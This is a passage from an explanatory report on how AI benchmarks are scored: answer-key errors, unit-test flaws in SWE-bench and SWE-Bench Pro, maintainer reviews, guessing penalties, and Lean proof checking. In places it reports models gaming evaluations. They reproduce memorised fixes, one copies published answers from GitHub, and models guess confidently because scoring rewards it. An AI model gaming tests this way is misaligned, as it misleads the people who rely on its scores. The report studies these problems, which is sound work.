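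Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts could settle on an answer. They left most questions from the humanities and engineering in the uncertain group. The subjects that were hardest to write a key for were therefore the hardest to audit, and anyone who uses only the verified questions will test an even narrower range of knowledge than the original exam did.

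The corrections raised seven models' scores by roughly 8 to 11 points without changing their order. This fits Hardt's defence of benchmarks (see "Machine translation and the score that needed no human judge"), since the errors had lowered every score by a similar amount. Some of the gain may be artificial, because the auditors used models' answers as evidence when deciding which keys to change. If so, this did not favour Alibaba, whose model gained no more than its rivals.

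### From 8 percent to 74 percent

The best score on HLE rose from about 8 percent in January 2025 to 25.3 percent for GPT-5, released that August. Live Science gives 48.4 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, and Anthropic reported 74.2 percent in November 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, which used tools. The questions have been public since the launch, so some of the rise may come from models being trained on them. The organisers keep a private set of questions to detect this.

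If experts dispute 15 percent of the key, even a perfect model would score only about 85 percent, so models have little room left to improve on the original exam. The organisers planned for this by announcing HLE-Rolling, a version that they would keep updating. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original in its index with HLE-Diamond, which the company's *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, scored 37 percent, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report. The 31-point gap means that the new version can still separate strong models.

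### How 445 benchmarks were scored

HLE's designers took more care than most. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed the language-model benchmarks presented at six leading conferences. They started with 46,114 papers, from 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and from 2020 to 2024 for the others. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and either "language model" or "LLM" left 2,189. A language model screened out the irrelevant papers, leaving 522, and 29 experts read these and kept 445. For each benchmark, an expert answered a fixed list of questions about what it was meant to measure, where its tasks came from, how they were scored and what its designers claimed.

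| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Exact matching for at least some of the scoring | 81.3% |
| Exact matching only | 40.7% |
| A model judge for at least some of the scoring | 17.1% |
| Human ratings for at least some of the scoring | 13.0% |
| Data reused from other benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Human exams or other existing material | 38.2% |
| No definition of the construct | 21.8% |
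| A definition, but a contested one | 37.4% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Exact matching means that a program checks whether the output is the same as the key. In the review, 78.2 percent of the benchmarks defined their construct, and 47.8 percent of those definitions covered something contested or hard to define, such as harmlessness. Multiplying these figures gives about 37 percent of all the benchmarks. Adding those with no definition, about 59 percent had an unclear construct. Yet four in five benchmarks used a scoring rule that leaves no doubt about the mark. This fits Wallach and colleagues' complaint that researchers often go straight from a loose concept to an instrument.

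Reusing an exam saves the work of writing questions, but it also keeps design choices that suited the original candidates. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't measure how well it handles large numbers.

The review left out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, and it ends in 2024, before model judges became as common as they are now. When a second expert repeated the coding for 46 of the papers, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact shares could therefore shift somewhat, though hardly enough to change the overall finding on exact matching.

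### Whether tests of the same thing agree

A benchmark might still work even if its designers never defined what it was for. One way to check is to see whether it agrees with other tests of the same construct, and agrees less with tests of different ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues did this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, then ranked the models on each one and correlated the rankings. They dropped four benchmarks because of saturation and four because small differences in how models formatted their answers were distorting the results.

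Capability benchmarks ranked models similarly, whether or not they were meant to measure the same thing. A ranking from a reasoning test matched the ranking from a knowledge test about as well as it matched one from another reasoning test. Summarisation was the only exception. Epoch AI's finding that scores are highly correlated across subjects is useful to people who want to rank models, but these tests can't be used to distinguish a model that reasons well from one that merely knows a great deal. Among safety benchmarks, tests with the same label often agreed weakly or even ranked models in opposite orders. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof of bad design, since a word such as "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

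The scoring format mattered more than the subject. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the researchers estimated that sharing a format (multiple choice, short answers checked by exact match, or free answers marked by a model judge) raised the correlation between two rankings by 0.275, while sharing a construct raised it by 0.138. When they only distinguished model judges from the other formats, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of the construct disappeared.

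A question with a fixed answer can end up testing something other than what was intended. BBQ, a widely reported benchmark, is meant to measure social bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other tests of bias.

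To keep scoring automatic, the study excluded benchmarks that need human markers, so it cannot show whether human judgement would have separated the constructs better. It also does not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a strong model's score on almost everything.

### Answering without the question

The options in a multiple-choice question can also give the answer away. Question writers usually start with the right answer and then invent wrong ones. The wrong ones often resemble each other, or are vaguer or shorter, so the right one stands out.

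Nikhil Chandak and colleagues measured this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). According to shash42, who worked on the project, they trained a simple classifier that saw only the options, not the question. It could choose correctly at least half the time on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that is supposed to require looking at pictures. Most of those questions have ten options, so blind guessing would succeed about one time in ten. The result is a lower bound, since a better classifier might find more clues. It shows that a developer could raise the score a long way without improving a model's understanding of pictures, though not that current models answer from the options alone when they can also see the question.

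Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as a remedy. The model writes its own answer without seeing the options, and a second model judges whether it means the same as the one in the key. They compared this with human grading of answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Even small judge models agreed with the human graders almost as well as the graders agreed with each other, while multiple-choice results agreed with the graders poorly. Several models changed places in the rankings when answer matching replaced multiple choice.

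HLE already marks its short-answer questions in much the same way, and models did worse on them than on its multiple-choice questions. But answer matching doesn't work for every question. Some of HLE's multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible of the options given, and have no single right answer without those options.

### Why guessing pays, and how to stop it

With ordinary marking, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence, since developers want high scores. OpenAI illustrated the point with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, was right 24 percent of the time and wrong 75 percent. A version of GPT-5 was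 right 22 percent of the time, wrong 26 percent, and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy alone the older model was slightly better, though it made almost three times as many errors.

The remedy is to charge for mistakes. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold that the examiner announces in advance. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect to score

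*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

if it answers. That is better than zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Multiplying out gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, and so *p* > *t*. Answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60 percent sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should say that it doesn't know.

Exams for people have long used a milder form of this rule. Until 2016 the SAT, an American college entrance test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong choice among five options. This corresponds to *t* = 0.2 and only cancels the benefit of blind guessing. With *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses a full point, and the two OpenAI models would score −51 and −4 per hundred questions, with the more cautious one well ahead.

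Errors in the key do more harm when wrong answers are penalized, however. With *t* = 0.75, a model that answers correctly gets −3 instead of 1 if the key is wrong. If 15 percent of the keys were wrong, a perfect model would average 0.85 − 0.15 × 3, or 0.40. Wrong keys already distort measurements of confidence. HLE reports calibration error, the gap between models' stated confidence and their accuracy. Zhai and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on the corrected questions, so more than half of its apparent overconfidence there came from faulty questions and keys.

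Few people have adopted the penalty so far. HLE reports its confidence figures separately, and a wrong guess carries no penalty in the headline score. Artificial Analysis has gone a little further with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that also records how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on this test 8 percent of its overall index and the avoidance of false answers 4 percent. By October the weights were 10 and 5 percent, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models. The incentive is modest, but developers follow the index closely, so it is harder to ignore than a separate table of confidence errors.

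### What fixed answers measure well

Some constructs consist of questions with right answers. A pharmacist needs to know the maximum dose of a drug, and a test with an answer key is a good way to find out whether a model can state it correctly. Phan and colleagues say that a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions but would not by itself show that a model can do research.

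Public questions with a fixed answer key also let anyone repeat a test and check a developer's figures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that even flawed benchmarks can give a sound estimate of an ability if there are enough of them, because their separate errors tend to average out. Averaging reduces the effect of occasional errors in the answer keys, but not of a bias that the tests share. The 56-benchmark study suggests that the scoring format introduces such a bias.

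Questions that are easy to mark are particularly useful for testing reliability, which requires asking the same thing many times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google benchmark, has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four similar ones. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on single attempts, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Mistakes in reading pictures accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to think helped much less with these mistakes than with those involving text.

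## Coding tasks scored by unit tests

Two programmers can fix the same bug with very different code, so an answer key is of little use for scoring their work. Unit tests avoid this problem by checking only what the code does. Benchmark designers can therefore set far more realistic tasks in programming than in most subjects and still score them automatically.

### How a repair becomes a task

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, mostly on the website GitHub. Someone who finds a bug opens an "issue" describing it, and anyone may then propose a change to the code, called a pull request. The project's maintainers review the change and merge it into the main version if they are satisfied.

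Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the ones that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and required at least one test to go from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, about one pull request in forty.

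For each task, a model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase, averaging 438,000 lines, as it stood before the repair. Without access to the tests, it has to produce a patch, a list of changes to particular lines. The scoring program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set contains the tests that failed before the human repair and passed after it. The second, typically about 50 tests, contains those that passed both before and after, and it checks whether the patch has broken anything. A patch that fails any test in either set scores zero. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks.

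The need for tests also determined what kinds of work the benchmark contains. It leaves out jobs such as rewriting a confusing manual page or simplifying a tangled design, which a maintainer can do without adding a test that failed before the change. Jimenez and colleagues did not have to score the examples they collected for training a model, so they dropped the requirement for tests and quickly gathered 19,000.

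A second filter narrowed the range further. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks, chosen after three software engineers checked each of 1,699 candidates for vague descriptions and unfair tests. This subset became the standard measure of coding ability in announcements of new models. In the Epoch AI report *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) point out that both filters favour small, clearly described bugs. The engineers estimated that an experienced colleague could finish 39 percent of the tasks in under 15 minutes and another 52 percent within an hour, and that only three of the 500 would take more than four hours. Nearly half the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django.

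### Passing the tests and still needing work

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do without supervision, has studied what unit tests miss in the tasks they cover. Its *Research Update*, published in August 2025, describes how an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues came from an earlier trial of whether AI speeds up experienced developers, and had taken the human maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

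METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand, and judged that none could be merged without substantial further work. Every patch had at least three of five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
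| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The last column has only four patches, so each one counts for 25 percentage points. Still, apart from the first row, the problems were about as common in patches that passed as in patches that failed. These are left-out qualities in the strict sense, since the test result gave almost no information about them. The first row is more surprising because one of the four patches passed every test even though its main function was wrong, which is the fault that tests exist to catch.

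The result of zero out of 15 understates how useful the agent was. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a patch that had passed the tests up to standard, about a third of the time the original job took. This estimate is rough, and the people who made it did not maintain the projects. Both projects are also unusually strict about documentation and testing, as projects with hundreds of contributors tend to be, so a small company might have accepted some of the same patches.

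### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR published a much stronger study. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues, almost a fifth of the benchmark. The maintainers worked in GitHub, much as they normally would, and weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, a fault that all four passing patches in the earlier study shared.

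The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had really merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. A maintainer's decision evidently depends partly on who is reviewing and when. It would be unfair to hold the models to a standard of 100 percent that accepted human work does not reach, so METR divided each acceptance rate by the human one:

normalised rate = acceptance rate / 0.68.

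If the maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 0.34/0.68, or 50 percent. The test scores need no adjustment because every human repair passes the tests.

On average the test score was 24.2 points higher than the normalised acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Before normalising, the gap was 34.9 points. Together the two gaps show roughly what the averages were. If *t* is the share of attempts that pass the tests and *m* the share that maintainers accept, then

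*t* − *m* = 34.9 and *t* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *m*(1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so *m* is about 23 percent and *t* is about 58 percent. Normalising raises the 23 percent to 33 percent. This count assumes the maintainers would have refused every patch that failed the tests.

The 68 percent is probably the least reliable number here, since it is based on 47 patches and has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR left out of its error bars. If the true figure were 55 percent, the average gap would shrink to about 16 points, and if it were 81 percent, the gap would grow to about 30. The gap is real, but its size is less certain than the standard error suggests. Some maintainers may also have recognised fixes that their own project had merged, which would raise the human figure and make the models look worse by comparison.

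The maintainers rejected some patches merely for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, and others for more serious reasons, such as breaking code elsewhere or failing to fix the bug. Among Anthropic's models, later versions tended to fail for less serious reasons. The acceptance rate hardly changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

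It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), which is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a growing gap. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, acceptance was estimated to have risen faster than test scores.

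METR cautions that the study does not show that the models were unable to satisfy a maintainer. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets feedback and tries again. METR thinks better instructions might well have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and several generations have followed. METR's other well-known measure, the time horizon, is also far lower when maintainers judge the work (see "The time horizon and the tasks it could not include").

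Nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer models. The closest evidence comes from real projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tracked pull requests that people and coding agents opened in five repositories in the first half of 2025. Maintainers merged 41 percent of the 1,059 from agents and 80 percent of the 953 from people. These were real merge decisions, whereas METR's reviews took place in an artificial setting. However, the agents may have had different tasks from the people, and their models are at least as old as METR's. Among the pull requests that fixed slow code, the paper found no link between including a test and getting merged.

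### Tests that reject good work

Unit tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI concluded that overly strict tests had spoiled SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of OpenAI's older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks.

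The most common flaw, found in 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, was tests that required unspecified details. For example, one issue asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named get_annotation, the original programmer's name for it, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the task description did not mention. One such task came from a fix to the mathematics library SymPy that resolved three issues at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining flawed tasks, 5.1 percent of those audited, had assorted problems.

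About 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or 59.4 percent, were faulty, which is 16 percent of all 500 tasks in the benchmark. Some press accounts, including The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, wrongly give 59.4 percent as the share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI had picked those 138 tasks because models struggled with them, so they were bound to contain a disproportionate number of faulty ones. But nobody audited the remaining 362, so 16 percent is closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

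Even 16 percent is well above Epoch AI's June 2025 estimate, by Brand and Denain, that 5 to 10 percent of tasks were flawed. Of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, they reviewed 40 and judged 14 (35 percent) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives 30 bad tasks, or 6 percent of the benchmark. They raised the figure to 10 percent to allow for flaws in tasks that only one or two systems had solved.

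The teams disagree partly because they suspected different numbers of tasks. If OpenAI's reviewers had also rejected 35 percent of their 138, they would have found 48 bad tasks, or just under 10 percent of the benchmark, in line with Epoch AI's upper figure. The rest of the difference must come from the reviewing itself. OpenAI had more reviewers, and they could learn from dozens of attempts at each task. Brand and Denain said they had judged strictly to get an upper limit, but that limit now looks too low. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page currently labels the benchmark "Flawed".

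METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch they would have merged. With so few issues, the true share of such issues could be as high as 19 percent. This result is more reassuring than OpenAI's, but the two groups answered slightly different questions. A patch can work without being good enough to merge, so OpenAI's engineers would have counted some rejections as unfair that a maintainer would not.

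Faulty tests also give an advantage to models that have seen the answers. The original fixes are public, and OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter named edit_only, which the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name at about version 4.1. If 82 tasks really were impossible to solve honestly, a perfect programmer who had not seen the answers would score about 84 percent, and the best reported score was already 80.9 percent.

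Developers also train models on tasks like these, and a bad test can teach a model that a correct fix is wrong (see "Mathematics and training on answers that can be checked"). *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from one popular training set and judged that the tests in 1,091 of them would reject a correct fix.

### The replacement that lasted five months

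OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released the previous autumn. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to have longer tasks that were harder to memorise. They drew 1,865 problems from 41 projects, some of them the private code of start-up companies. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, human experts rewrote each task as a problem statement with a list of requirements, so that a solver would have enough information. The scoring method was the same as for SWE-bench Verified. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

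OpenAI then audited those 731 tasks too, and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents with access to the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the public set. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation.

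The experts' rewriting had evidently not solved the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a case in which the instructions asked for a single space and the hidden test expected two. According to OpenAI, such mismatches occur because programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change and never intended them as a fair standard for every possible solution. The audit also found tests that were too weak. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the public tasks, more than twice as many as the AI agents did.

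Others had noticed similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable. The company Datacurve checked 30 of the tasks, using a model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found that the tests rejected 24 percent of correct solutions and accepted 8.5 percent of wrong ones. Datacurve was launching a rival benchmark at the time, and a model judge makes mistakes too, but the result agrees in direction with OpenAI's.

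OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task for either benchmark, so nobody else can rescore the models without the bad tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, asks for a public audit trail with every leaderboard, including a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. This seems a modest request, since the auditors must already have the verdicts.

### What came next

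Some researchers have repaired the old tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) kept all 731 tasks, but engineers rewrote instructions and tests that didn't match each other. Before releasing a repaired task, they checked that someone working only from the new instructions could pass the hidden tests. They also cut off the agents' internet access. One leading model had copied the published answer from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those once GitHub was blocked.

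*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that scores patches by whether a project's maintainers would accept them. It comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to build 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and listed the requirements a patch must meet for them to accept it. A patch that fails any of these requirements, called "blockers", scores zero. A patch that meets them all gets a score that also depends on lesser matters such as style.

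Lu and colleagues still use unit tests to check whether the code works, as they prefer them for anything a program can check. If a test is too narrow, they use a language model to adapt it to the names the agent has chosen. They also run the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where a useful test should fail. A model judge scores the rest, such as readability. At the launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 percent on the full set and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest tasks.

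Some of the blockers are demanding. One task asks for a new function to print warnings throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output is identical, but the patch fails because the two methods might produce different output if someone later changed the function. Many reviewers would object to that code, though perhaps not all of them would refuse to merge it. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human repairs that their own projects had accepted, so one maintainer's written standards are bound to include some personal taste.

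FrontierCode is also hard for outsiders to check, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from learning them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels it "Not enough info". Even so, it has largely replaced SWE-Bench Pro in one widely followed ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that the company replaced its version of SWE-Bench Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in June 2026, switched from DeepSWE to FrontierCode in October, and moved to FrontierCode 2.0 in November.

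A newer benchmark, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), automates more of the scoring. It contains 100 change requests that working engineers wrote for 87 projects, and each request has its own grader. Most of the criteria are checks that a program can run, and some check for faults that would make a maintainer reject the change. A partly successful patch earns partial credit. Nearly half the tasks include extra patches that test the grader, including lazy ones it must fail and unusual but correct ones it must pass. These patches directly check for both of the errors that OpenAI found, which SWE-bench's method of collecting tasks did not do.

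### Why tests remain useful for comparing systems

Datacurve's two error rates make it possible to work out what bad tests do to a comparison. Suppose a system really solves a share *q* of the tasks. If the tests reject 24 percent of its correct patches and accept 8.5 percent of its wrong ones, its score will be

0.76*q* + 0.085(1 − *q*) = 0.085 + 0.675*q*.

A system that solves 50 percent of the tasks scores 42, and one that solves 70 percent scores 56. Both scores are too low, and the difference between them has shrunk from 20 points to 13.5. As long as the error rates are the same for every system, the tests narrow the gaps between scores without changing their order. METR likewise says that its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

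However, the error rates sometimes differ between models. A model that has memorized the original fix will pass narrow tests that other models fail. Models can also differ in coding style. In METR's sample, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the maintainers found substantially more quality problems in GPT-5's code. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 moved ahead of Anthropic's with Claude Opus 4.8.

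The SWE-ABS project wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that the new tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 entries, and that all 30 changed rank. Entries at the top of a crowded leaderboard are often separated by very little, so these results cast more doubt on small leads than on large ones. Errors in the tests could not plausibly explain the rise from Claude 2's 2 percent to the scores of 2025.

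The other advantage of tests is that they can be rerun with almost no effort. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches for METR, while Pigott's graders scored 3,495 attempts by seven models. Comparing models with similar scores takes about that many attempts, and sometimes more. On Pigott's benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7 percent, but about 500 attempts by each were too few to establish which was better.

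## Mathematics and training on answers that can be checked

A mathematical proof covers every case, whereas a unit test tries a program on only a few inputs. A computer can check the whole proof if somebody writes it in a formal language. Pure mathematics is therefore the field where automatic scoring comes closest to measuring what researchers care about, since much of what mathematicians want to know is whether a statement is true. Developers use the same checks to train their models, so the choice of what to score also affects what the models learn.

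### From a final number to a checked proof

Most mathematical benchmarks have checked only the final answer. The most ambitious of them was FrontierMath, which Epoch AI launched in November 2024 with several hundred original problems by professional mathematicians. Each answer is a number or another definite object that a program can check against the correct one, and the writers tried to choose answers too complicated to guess. The leading models solved less than 2 percent of the problems at first. A month later OpenAI's o3 scored 25 percent, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard called the big news of the week in a blog post.

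As with Humanity's Last Exam, a matching answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. For example, when every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the largest possible number of regions inside the circle is 1 for one point, 2 for two, 4 for three and 8 for four. Someone who guesses that the number keeps doubling will answer 16 for five points, which is right, and 32 for six, which is wrong (there are 31). The guesser would get full marks on a benchmark that included only the five-point question.

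The format also excludes most research problems, which require a proof. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, would be useless as a FrontierMath question because a model could guess "true", the answer most mathematicians expect, without proving it.

Lean, a programming language, removes both limits. A mathematician or a model writes the statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from definitions and theorems it has already accepted. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) explain that this suits AI because only the kernel has to be trustworthy. The proof can come from any source, and checking it doesn't require an answer key.

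The method works on proofs that nobody could read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker and announced the next day that it had "full confidence" in the result, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Benchmarks of formal proof have meanwhile saturated. In May 2026 the AI company Logical Intelligence (2026) announced that its agent had solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which is based on an American undergraduate competition. The previous summer, the best systems had solved less than 2 percent.

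Lean's kernel is software and can have bugs. The security company Trail of Bits found one that let a bogus, very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Lean's developers have since fixed it. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

A harder problem is making sure that the code states the theorem people have in mind. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a careless translation of an ordinary formula can change its meaning. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at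 Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof do not match. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The dispute over OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is about the statement that was proved. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. Running the checker cannot settle this, because its kernel has no access to the prize rules. Keles makes the same point about software in a blog post, writing that a machine checks the facts a person chose to state, and that two people would seldom choose the same ones.

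### What 722 manuscripts revealed

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published what it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. An exam with an answer key could not have measured this ability, because nobody had the answers.

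Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof. Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts. One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on its construction. Lean rejects a step with the wrong sign, so a formal version of the argument would have exposed the mistake before publication. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

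Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4 percent, but this counts only errors found on the first day, when hardly anyone could have read much of the collection. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-checked manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

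If each of the 372 groups answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model made publishable progress on about 9 percent of them. Benchmarks have faults, but their results include failures. OpenAI has not published the problems the model failed on, though Sutherland has asked for them, so outsiders can see that it can solve some very hard problems but not which kinds it usually fails on.

The release also shows which qualities a correctness check leaves out. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems, and told her he would have thrown it away if he had received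 it as a journal editor. Others were more positive, and Hector Pasten in Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

Lean doesn't measure whether a theorem is interesting, either. A correct statement of the sum of two 900-digit numbers is a theorem, and there are infinitely many like it. Buzzard looked through 30 of the manuscripts in his area, number theory, and thought seven were relevant. Only one had a Lean proof.

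A correct proof that nobody understands is still worth having, because people can work on the explanation later without worrying that the result is false. Woit notes that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, outside groups were already using AI agents to write readable accounts of it.

### How a check becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers train a model with the same kind of check that a benchmark uses for scoring. Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, by a venture capital firm, gives a plain account of the idea. The procedure has four steps:

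1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
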